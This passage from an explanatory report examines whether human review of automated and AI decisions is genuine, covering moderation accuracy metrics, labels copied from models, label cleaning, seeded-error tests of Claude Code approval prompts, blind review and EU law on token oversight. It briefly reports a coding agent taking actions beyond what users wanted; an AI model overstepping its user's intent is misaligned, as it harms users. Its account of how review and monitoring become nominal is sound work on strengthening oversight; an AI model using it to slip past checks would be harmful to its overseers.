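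Meta also reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but for Facebook posts in individual EU languages it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The combined rate is probably lower because it also covers other automated actions, such as closing accounts, which far outnumber post removals.

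Meta calls the overturn rate only an approximate indicator, since some reversals don't correct an error and some errors never lead to a reversal. The rate also leaves out rule-breaking posts that the software failed to remove. Appeals from people who report posts reveal some of them. Facebook received 1.94 million complaints about posts it had left up, and then removed 190,252 items.

Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct." The second figure would be strong evidence of accuracy if independent auditors judged the content without seeing the software's decisions, but much weaker evidence if TikTok counted every decision that nobody successfully appealed.

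*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions across all platforms in the EU in the law's first two years, and that the platforms overturned about 30% of them.

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use the reporting templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). For each automated system, they must report accuracy, precision (the share of removed items that really broke a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system removed). Recall is especially useful because estimating it requires someone to look for violations the system missed.

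The templates don't specify which answers count as correct, although platforms must explain the measures they chose. Platforms report how many Maltese-speaking moderators they have, but the templates don't require them to report how often moderators override the classifier. Platforms count the actions they took solely by automated means and those they took without automation, but a post that a classifier labelled and a moderator then removed doesn't fit neatly into either group.

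### Grading a model with labels it influenced

A platform can easily overestimate its classifier's accuracy if it uses decisions from the queue as the answer key. Suppose moderators copy the model's answer on a share r of posts and label the rest correctly. The model's true accuracy is t. It matches every copied label, because the label is its own answer, and it matches a share t of the others. Its measured accuracy is therefore

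r + (1 − r)t

Suppose the model is right on 90% of posts (t), and reviewers copy its answer on 80% of posts (r) and label the rest correctly. Its measured accuracy is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98%, so the company measures a 2% error rate when the true rate is 10%.

The same measured accuracy can come from very different models:

| Share of labels copied | True accuracy if the model measures at 98% |
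|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% |

If the people who confirmed TikTok's decisions had copied 80% of them, the company's 97.6% would mean a true accuracy of 88%. There is no evidence that they did, but TikTok would need to explain its checks to rule out copying.

When moderators' answers are used to grade the model, its measured accuracy is the rate at which they agree with it. Scoring moderators on agreement would raise that rate, and a manager could report that the model had improved when only the moderators' answers had changed.

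The formula assumes that moderators copy right and wrong answers equally often and make no mistakes of their own. Mistaken overrides lower the measured accuracy. In the example, if moderators also wrongly changed 2% of the model's correct answers, its measured accuracy would be 96.2%. If they wrongly changed more than about 9%, the model would look worse than it is. Companies therefore have a fair reason to distrust measurements based on careless moderators' answers, but making moderators agree with the model would not fix those measurements.

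Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation. They graded GPT-4 and the open model Llama with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Without any change to the models, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels it had influenced.

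The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers. People working alone found only 4 quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Copied labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose the old model is right 90% of the time, moderators copied 80% of its answers and labelled the rest correctly, and a new model is right 95% of the time. If the two models' errors are unrelated and each post needs a yes-or-no answer, the new model will match about 88% of the labels, while the old one will match 98%. Even if the new model makes only half of the old one's errors and no others, it will match only 95%, so a company that relied on these labels would still keep the old model.

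### How accepted errors become training data

Companies train a classifier by showing it labelled posts and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Suppose the model labels 10,000 posts and gets 1,000 wrong, and moderators correct 200 of those errors. The other 800 go into the training data as correct answers, so the company trains the next model to repeat them.

Training can cope with many random mistakes, such as a moderator occasionally clicking the wrong button, because correct labels on similar posts usually outweigh them. Errors that moderators accept from a classifier are harder to remove because they tend to follow a pattern. One moderator told Bloomberg that AI could detect an exposed breast but might not account for a policy that allows images of breastfeeding.

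Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 breastfeeding photos. If moderators restore 20 and accept the other 80 removals, most of the labels will train the next model to remove such photos. If they restore 60, most will train it to leave them up. In this simple case, retraining fixes the error only if moderators reverse more than half of the wrong removals. Real systems can give corrections extra weight or learn differences between photos, so the threshold may differ. But a modest fall in the share of errors moderators catch can determine whether the next model repeats the error.

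Corrections do sometimes improve the model. Another moderator from Nigeria, whom the Bloomberg report calls Peter, reported slurs that the AI had missed. His company's system eventually began to detect specific words, including a derogatory Hausa term for marginalised groups. He took this as a sign that the company would soon stop needing him. Kevin also believed his corrections were training his replacement, though his bosses hadn't said so. Moderators who believe this have another reason to leave the model's errors uncorrected.

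Errors can also outlast the classifier that made them. Meta recently told staff to use its own language model, Muse Spark, for moderation instead of Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers accepted an older classifier's mistakes, the new model may learn them as human judgments, even though it works very differently.

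When no classifier flags a post, moderators see it only if a user reports it or an auditor happens to sample it. Otherwise, the company has no human label to learn from.

### Choosing labellers and cleaning their labels

AI companies also hire people to rank a language model's answers or rate their quality. The company can still favor labels that match somebody else's, even though a labeller who rates an answer has no single output to accept or override.

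*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments, along with good written answers to sensitive prompts.

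OpenAI's researchers used their own judgments as the answer key when testing candidate labellers, so the test favored people who agreed with them. This makes sense for spotting people who misunderstand the task. It is riskier for questions of taste, where a candidate who disagrees may represent a different group of users. The labellers OpenAI hired agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the test's standard of 75% agreement was demanding.

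*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of how language models favor their own answers, also compared labellers with human experts. Three trained labellers rated each answer, and the researchers removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks. A more experienced team rated 210 of the same items, and the labellers matched that team 91% of the time on average. Neither this check nor OpenAI's used a model's answers as the answer key. Companies publish little about how they score individual labellers, so these two projects can't show how common it is to score them against a model.

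Companies can also remove or change labels that a model disputes, a process known as label cleaning. One well-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in *Confident Learning* (2021). It works in four steps:

1. Split the labelled data into parts and train models so that each item gets a prediction from a model that hasn't seen its label.
2. For each category, calculate the average confidence the models have in that category for items that people put there.
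3. Flag an item if the model's confidence in a different category is above that category's average.
4. Remove the items most likely to have wrong labels and train a new model on the rest.

The method finds many real mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used it on ten widely used test sets and asked people to check the labels it flagged. About 51% were wrong, far more than in a random sample, so the method was a good guide to where people should look. But the rest were not clear mistakes, and automatically changing every flagged label would have spoiled many good ones.

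Some developers do something similar with a reward model, which learns from people's rankings to predict which of two answers they will prefer. The developers delete or reverse rankings that contradict the model's predictions. InstructGPT's reward model matched its labellers about 72% of the time, nearly as often as they matched one another. If OpenAI had deleted every ranking that conflicted with the reward model, it would have lost more than a quarter of them, including many that reflected ordinary differences of opinion.

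The effect of cleaning labels depends on who is wrong when the labeller and the model disagree. Suppose people label 10,000 items yes or no and get 10% wrong, a model gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 1,400 items. The labellers are wrong on 950 of these and the model on 450. Both are wrong on another 50 items, and comparing their answers can't reveal those errors.

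| What the company does with disputed labels | Labels left | Wrong labels | Correct labels on items the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 10,000 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Changes them to the model's answer | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Deletes them | 8,600 | 50 | 0 |
| Asks another person, who is right 90% of the time | 10,000 | 190 | 405 |

Deleting the disputed labels gives the cleanest data, with only 0.6% wrong. But it also removes all 450 examples from which the model could have learned about its errors. The only model errors left are the 50 that the labellers also made. If the company used the cleaned labels as a test, the model would score 100%.

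Automatic label cleaning removes mostly noise when people make random slips and the model has learned from many correct labels on similar items, but it removes important corrections when people know something the model hasn't learned. Mike Pappas, who runs the AI moderation company Modulate, gave Bloomberg the example of an ordinary word like "purple" becoming a racial slur. The first moderators to notice would flag posts that the model classified as harmless. Cleaning could delete their labels as mistakes, and the model would take longer to learn the slur.

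Asking another person to settle disputed items keeps most of the useful corrections. In the example, that person would review 1,400 items instead of 10,000, preferably without seeing either earlier answer. The company could also start with the most recent labels and those in less common languages, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

Cleaning becomes a form of agreement scoring if the company counts disputed labels against the people who made them. In the example, the labellers would appear to be wrong 14% of the time, though their real error rate is 10%. A labeller who copied the model would appear to make no mistakes, although 5% of those labels would be wrong. That is still half the labellers' real error rate, which is a strong argument for copying if the company only needs accurate labels. But copied labels are useless for improving the model, because they contain nothing the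 model didn't already produce.

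## Tests that show whether review still catches errors

An override rate of 1% can come from careful review of an excellent model or careless review of a poor one. The table shows three situations that would each produce 10 overrides in 1,000 cases.

| Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

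To find out which row describes its reviewers, an organization has to test them.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs software for developers. It has usually asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported that the figure was 97% by August. Users may have been paying less attention, the agent's requests may have become safer, or the mix of requests that triggered a prompt may have changed.

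Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. It points out that users do object to some things, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve. But a developer may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, whereas few people have a preference between two harmless commands.

Developers may also check an agent's work at other times. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one technology company. The developers restricted what an agent could do, agreed on a plan with it and checked the result, but rarely watched it work. One read every line of code, while others skimmed the agent's summary or relied on test results because these were easier to review than the code. A developer who works this way could approve every prompt and still catch a faulty program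 before anyone used it, but would be too late to stop a command that deletes a database.

### Seeded errors

Anthropic used seeded errors to test whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

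An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including all but 6 of those the testers rejected. Adding the testers' judgment would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

This is strong evidence that many approvals are automatic, but the 13.6% may not apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier could replace the prompts, and it didn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. The classifier does less well on some real mistakes. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

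Any organization can run a test like this in five steps:

1. Collect errors the model has really made, including rare but serious ones.
2. Have independent experts confirm that each output is wrong and that the file contains enough information to show it.
3. Place these cases in the queue at random times.
4. Record whether the reviewer overrides the output and whether the new decision is right.
5. Stop the reviewer's decision from taking effect.

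Seeding the review queue with known errors saves a lot of checking. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, an organization without seeded errors would have to check about 2,500 cases to find 50 errors.

A fairly small test can reveal nominal oversight. If a reviewer catches none of 60 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably below 5%, because someone who catches 5% of errors would miss all 60 only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of

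1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. That is enough to show that the reviewer catches a substantial share of such errors, but not to rank colleagues. Reliably telling a reviewer who catches 55% of errors from one who catches 65% would take nearly 400 seeded errors for each.

If the errors an organization chooses for the test are easier to spot than the model's usual errors, the catch rate will be too high. The test should also include errors in both directions, such as grades that are too high and grades that are too low. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The page showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly told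 each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

When the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave grades 22% further from the fair grade, but the supposed source made no clear difference when the 5 was too generous. An insurer that tests its reviewers by planting only wrong approvals could miss a similar tendency to accept wrong denials.

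### Safeguards in hospitals and courts

A seeded error in a live queue could hurt someone. Anthropic avoided this risk by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A hospital could use a copy of a closed case under an invented name and keep the copy out of real patients' records. The software should hold the reviewer's decision so it doesn't reach a pharmacist or nurse. Someone outside the test also needs to be on call, because a doctor who spots a dangerous dose may phone the ward instead of clicking a button.

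Reviewers should know that the organization plants errors in some cases, but not which ones. The organization should suspend the test when urgent cases are waiting, and keep the planted cases out of the model's training data. Courts should use only closed or invented files, because a judge who saw a false risk score for a real defendant might still be influenced by it after a correction.

### Threat images in airport screening

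Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners, though these screeners usually judge X-ray images without a model's recommendation. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then records whether the screener reports it. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

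The projected images also keep screeners looking for threats and give them feedback on their performance. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and a screener may go years without seeing a real bomb. Similarly, if an organization seeds errors for a month and then stops, its reviewers may catch fewer errors afterward.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the projected images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged about a third of the airport's images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in trays, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot badly placed images could score well without getting better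 at finding bombs.

Tests by people trying to evade detection can give much worse results. Fortune (2015) reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of about 4%. The 88% comes from a different country and a different test. The undercover teams were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and pat-downs. An AI company that expects someone to misuse its model should test its reviewers on errors that an adversary has tried to hide.

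### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool accidentally created a seeded-error test. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed workers the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right.

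Workers often overrode the tool when it showed the wrong score. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. For cases that should have triggered a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score workers saw, even when the displayed foster care risk score was more than 12 points too low.

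Workers were less successful with false alarms. They closed 43% of the cases the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 34% of all the cases it marked. Some of the wrongly marked cases may still have deserved an investigation because of what the caller had said.

The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after workers started an investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case to provide services for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had good reasons to investigate, but it doesn't show what happened to the families they decided not to investigate.

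The workers had advantages that other reviewers may lack. They had done the job before the tool existed, they heard the allegation, and they could open the family's records, which still showed the correct history. Some may have responded to this information without realizing that the score was wrong. A reviewer who sees only a model's summary of a case is much less likely to catch a similar fault.

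The fault occurred years before the interviews in which workers described pressure to agree with the tool, so it can't show how many errors they caught under that pressure. The county could find out by testing workers with invented cases.

### Ability and readiness to override

A seeded-error test should also include correct outputs, to measure the false override rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity, which d′ measures, and response bias, a person's readiness to report an error.

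The usual measure of response bias is

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

A higher c means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before overriding. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, but the catch rate falls to 30% after the employer introduces agreement scoring. The false override rate can help explain the drop.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
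|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agreement scoring | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Still reads every file but is more reluctant to override | 30% | 0.23% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Accepts half of the outputs without reading the files | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The comparison requires many cases, so it works better for a team than for one person. Out of 1,000 correct outputs, the reluctant reviewer would wrongly change about 2 and the one who skips files about 10. The comparison also relies on the theory's assumption that the evidence reviewers see follows two normal curves with the same spread, one for errors and one for correct outputs.

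Langer and colleagues note that the method can also measure how well people detect unfair outputs, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. For example, which of a lending model's outputs count as errors depends on whether the standard requires it to approve the same share of men and women or to treat applicants with the same finances alike.

### Blind review of a random sample

Unlike seeded errors, which test reviewers on errors the organization already knows about, blind review can reveal errors nobody has thought of. The organization takes a random sample of ordinary cases and randomly divides them between reviewers who see the model's output and reviewers who don't. Both groups need the same files, time and reasons to take the decision seriously.

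Suppose blind reviewers match the model in 88% of cases and reviewers who see its output match it in 99%. The 11-point gap shows that seeing the output changes decisions. With 500 cases in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 3 points.

The gap doesn't show whether the influence is good or bad, so independent experts have to judge the cases in which a reviewer and the model disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the model. At these rates, blind reviewers would disagree with the model in 120 of every 1,000 cases, and reviewers who see its answer would disagree in 10. Because the decisions are yes or no, either the reviewer or the model is right in each disagreement.

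- **Harmful influence:** The experts side with the blind reviewers in 80 of the 120 disagreements and with the other reviewers in 8 of the 10. Blind review produces 40 more correct decisions than the model alone, and ordinary review 6 more. Seeing the output therefore costs 34 correct decisions per 1,000 cases.
- **Helpful influence:** The experts side with the blind reviewers in only 30 of the 120 disagreements, and still in 8 of the other 10. Blind review now produces 60 fewer correct decisions than the model alone, so seeing the output adds 66 correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

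The experts should also check a sample of cases in which everyone agreed. Otherwise, the organization will miss errors that the model and its reviewers share.

Using another AI system as the expert is cheaper but riskier. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about giving the same request to two agents and trusting the answer more if both agreed. But AI systems can make the same mistakes, especially if they are closely related. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) set up the language model GPT-4o in eight ways to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic. In 191 cases, all eight versions gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' choice. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but the versions' agreement wasn't independent evidence that the model was right.

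Blind review can also fail if the file reveals the model's answer, for example because a nurse has already acted on it. Reviewers may also take less care if they know a blind decision won't affect anyone.

### Recording a decision before the output appears

The sequential arrangement is cheaper because it doesn't need two groups. Each reviewer records a decision before seeing the model's output and can revise it afterward. The organization can measure the model's influence on each person by counting how often they switch to the model's answer. With an answer key, it can also check whether switching helps.

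Recording a decision first doesn't necessarily make reviewers more independent. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that an AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

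The participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who recorded their own answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. But the answers participants recorded before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate, so they could still do the task. Many gave up correct answers once they saw the AI's.

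The researchers needed the recorded first answers to show this, so recording them is useful for measurement even though it didn't protect the participants from the AI's errors. The results also support the case for agreement, because participants would have done better in the first block by accepting every AI suggestion.

Only 12.5% of participants said afterward, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. In practice, a fault would probably develop differently and a physician would know more about the patient. Still, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a malfunction because they can track results across many patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a person checks individual outputs.

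Recording first answers works less well once reviewers know someone will compare their answers with the model's. They may try to guess the model's answer, or enter anything to get to the next screen. Varying which cases require a first answer and keeping the comparison out of performance reviews reduce both problems.

### Review times, differences between reviewers and model updates

An organization can use records it already has to compare review times with the shortest time in which someone could do the work. A 2,000-word file takes about eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An experienced reviewer may need only one page of it, so timing careful reviewers on similar cases gives a better minimum. If most decisions take less than that, review is probably nominal, as it seems to have been for the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. A longer time proves much less, because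 a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

Comparing reviewers works best when the software assigns cases at random. If the average override rate is 2%, a reviewer with 500 cases should make about 10 overrides, and chance would usually put the number between 4 and 16. A reviewer with none, or with 40, has almost certainly been working differently from their colleagues. The numbers don't show who is better. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges' override rates had no significant relationship with their skill. An organization should use these differences to decide whose cases to sample. If all reviewers have similar override rates, they may all be inattentive.

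An organization can also test its reviewers when it updates the model. Suppose an insurer runs the old and new versions on requests from before and after the update, and picks out those that the old version recommends approving and the new one recommends denying. If reviewers approved 96% of these requests before the update and 10% after it, they were mostly following the model, because the requests were similar. The new version may be right, so independent experts still have to judge a sample. Giving the update to a random half of the reviewers first would rule out other explanations, such as a new coverage policy.

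An update can change many outputs even if overall accuracy stays the same. Yorke's eight versions of GPT-4o were all between 68% and 70% accurate, but on 24% of the questions they didn't all give the same answer. Even with no change in the setup, 5% of questions got a different answer at least once in five runs. The insurer should measure this variation between runs before it attributes a change to the update.

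An update can also change which cases reviewers see. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person would have sent between 0.9% and 41% of answers, depending on which of Yorke's eight versions produced them. A reviewer's override rate could rise or fall after such a change even if their judgment stayed the same.

### When a measure becomes a target

All of these measures become less reliable when someone's pay or reputation depends on them. If an employer requires a 5% override rate, reviewers can change a discharge date by one day or reverse a decision that hardly matters. If it requires eight minutes per file, they can leave the file open. They can also warn each other about seeded errors, or try to spot which files are tests instead of looking for mistakes.

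Managers have similar incentives. A manager who needs a high catch rate can test reviewers with easy errors or drop the ones they miss. Dropping them is sometimes justified. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, reassesses projected threat images that screeners often miss, because the images may be unrealistically hard. But removing difficult images just to improve the results raises the catch rate without improving screening.

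The TSA's covert tests show that results can depend on who runs the tests. Staff at each airport had arranged for people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). TSA officials thought local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. At 7 of 10 airports that GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. Screeners who recognized testers could have inflated the earlier results, even if nobody meant to cheat.

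Missing results can also be misleading. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no threat image data in 2013. The TSA blamed incompatible software and old machines that could not upload results automatically, but it had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. If the airports with the worst results are the least likely to report them, the national average will look too good.

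An organization can protect its measures by having people outside the review team choose the tests and hold the answer key. It should use several measures, since a reviewer can increase the recorded review time by leaving a file open, but this doesn't improve the catch rate. It should use team results to decide on training, staffing and changes to the model, and avoid rewarding or punishing individuals for small differences in their scores. If a reviewer repeatedly misses serious errors, the organization still has to act, but it should look at the reviewer's actual cases first.

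### A measurement plan for an AI company

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with real people, which take a lot of resources. An AI company can use fewer resources by testing samples. Suppose it has 20 reviewers who check 50,000 agent actions every three months. A model recommends whether to allow or block each action, and the reviewers decide.

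1. **Set the standard first.** Before collecting data, the company decides what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards. Final decisions should be more accurate than the model alone, or at least as accurate as unassisted reviewers. The company also decides how much worse it is to allow a dangerous action than to block a safe one.
2. **Give the tests to an independent team.** This team chooses the cases, holds the answer key and reports to someone who doesn't manage the reviewers.
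3. **Run a blind review.** The team randomly selects 1,000 actions and hides the model's recommendation for half of them. Outside experts judge every disagreement and 200 of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the model.
4. **Seed 400 errors.** Each reviewer gets 20, spread over the three months. They make up less than 1% of the queue and include both dangerous actions the model would allow and safe ones it would block. If reviewers catch 60% overall, the margin of error is about 5 points, or somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot. For one reviewer it is about 21 points, too wide for a performance rating.
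5. **Check real overrides.** Experts judge a random 200 of them to see how often reviewers were right. This also gives the team an estimate of the false override rate.
6. **Look for fatigue.** The team compares catch rates early and late in a shift, and checks review times against the minimum.
7. **Repeat the tests after major updates.** The team replaces old seeded errors, especially any that reviewers have discussed.

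The company should also be ready to learn that its reviewers make decisions worse. If they do, it could give them more information, limit overrides to the kinds of cases where they do better than the model, or stop using human review for routine actions. Anthropic automated most routine approvals in Claude Code but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

The independent team also needs to find out what the company rewards. It should collect bonus formulas, performance reviews, promotion criteria and managers' dashboards. Agreement may appear under another name, such as "consistency" or "quality", and a speed bonus can favor agreement without mentioning it. The team should also follow a sample of overrides to see what happened next, such as whether reviewers had to explain them to a manager.

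Confidential interviews with current and former reviewers can reveal pressure that was never written down. The team can then compare the ratings reviewers received with their accuracy on the seeded and expert-checked cases. If similarly accurate reviewers got better ratings when they agreed with the model more often, the company was probably rewarding agreement. Twenty reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion, so the team should combine several years of ratings.

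If the company finds that it rewards reviewers for agreeing with the model, it can remove that reward for a randomly chosen half of them first. It can then repeat the seeded-error test to see whether that half's decisions improve more than the other half's.

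## What law requires of human review, and what regulators and courts can inspect

A company can test its reviewers and read its own bonus formulas, but a rejected applicant or a regulator needs legal grounds to demand the test results or formulas. In the European Union, those grounds often come from data protection law, which treats a decision differently if the human reviewer has no real influence on it. In the United States, they more often come from industry-specific rules or from a company's promise that a person will decide.

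### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

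These restrictions don't apply if an employee makes the decision with a model's help, so organizations have a reason to involve an employee. The European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) anticipate this and state that an organization can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without actually influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Review has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

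Agreement scoring could reduce human review to a formality. Suppose a lender lets its loan officers override any rejection, but each override lowers the officer's bonus. A rejected applicant could argue that the officer has authority only on paper. The lender could answer that its officers read every file and still override the model when they are sure. No court appears to have ruled on such an arrangement, but a judge would probably want to know what the officers did when the file contradicted the model's decision.

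If the lender lost that argument, its decision could still be lawful if the lender showed that the contract made an automated decision necessary. It would then owe the applicant a human review on request. If the second reviewer's bonus also depended on agreement, that review would have the same problem.

### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

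The ruling makes agreement rates relevant evidence of how strongly a lender relies on a score, but they aren't conclusive. A lender may refuse most people with low scores because their files also show missed payments. An investigator would learn more from applicants with a low score and an otherwise good file. If the lender refuses nearly all of them too, it is probably following the score.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at human review in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than a symbolic act. In a related ruling, the court ordered Ola to explain how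 it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles to manage its drivers.

An organization therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers do, because a description of the review team may not persuade a court. Records of justified overrides and results from tests with seeded errors would help. Neither the SCHUFA judgment nor the Amsterdam rulings set an agreement rate above which review becomes token.

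### What three data protection authorities say about reviewers' working conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has written most directly about reviewers' fear of their employers. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it argues that people can act on their own judgment only if they don't fear "implicit or explicit consequences" from their organization for overriding a system. It also notes that people may hesitate to override a system because it could later turn out to have been right. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so ignoring its advice isn't in itself illegal for an employer.

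The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisors could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The managers apparently did this without a scoring system, so an inspector could have found no agreement target in those offices and still missed the pressure on advisors.

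A target can also discourage overrides without measuring agreement. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

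The EDPS wants employers to match review time to the difficulty of the decision. For example, checking that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver has committed an offense. The EDPS also recommends regular outside audits of how much reviewers rely on a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish police tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this may reflect trust in the tool, but questions how independent the officers' judgment was.

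An auditor can get a little more out of such a figure. Reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides, so

catch rate ≤ override rate / model's error rate

If VioGén had been wrong in 10% of cases, officers who overrode it in 5% could have corrected at most half of its errors. If it had been wrong in 2%, they could have corrected all of its errors. The auditor still needs to know the correct ratings to find out how many errors the officers actually corrected.

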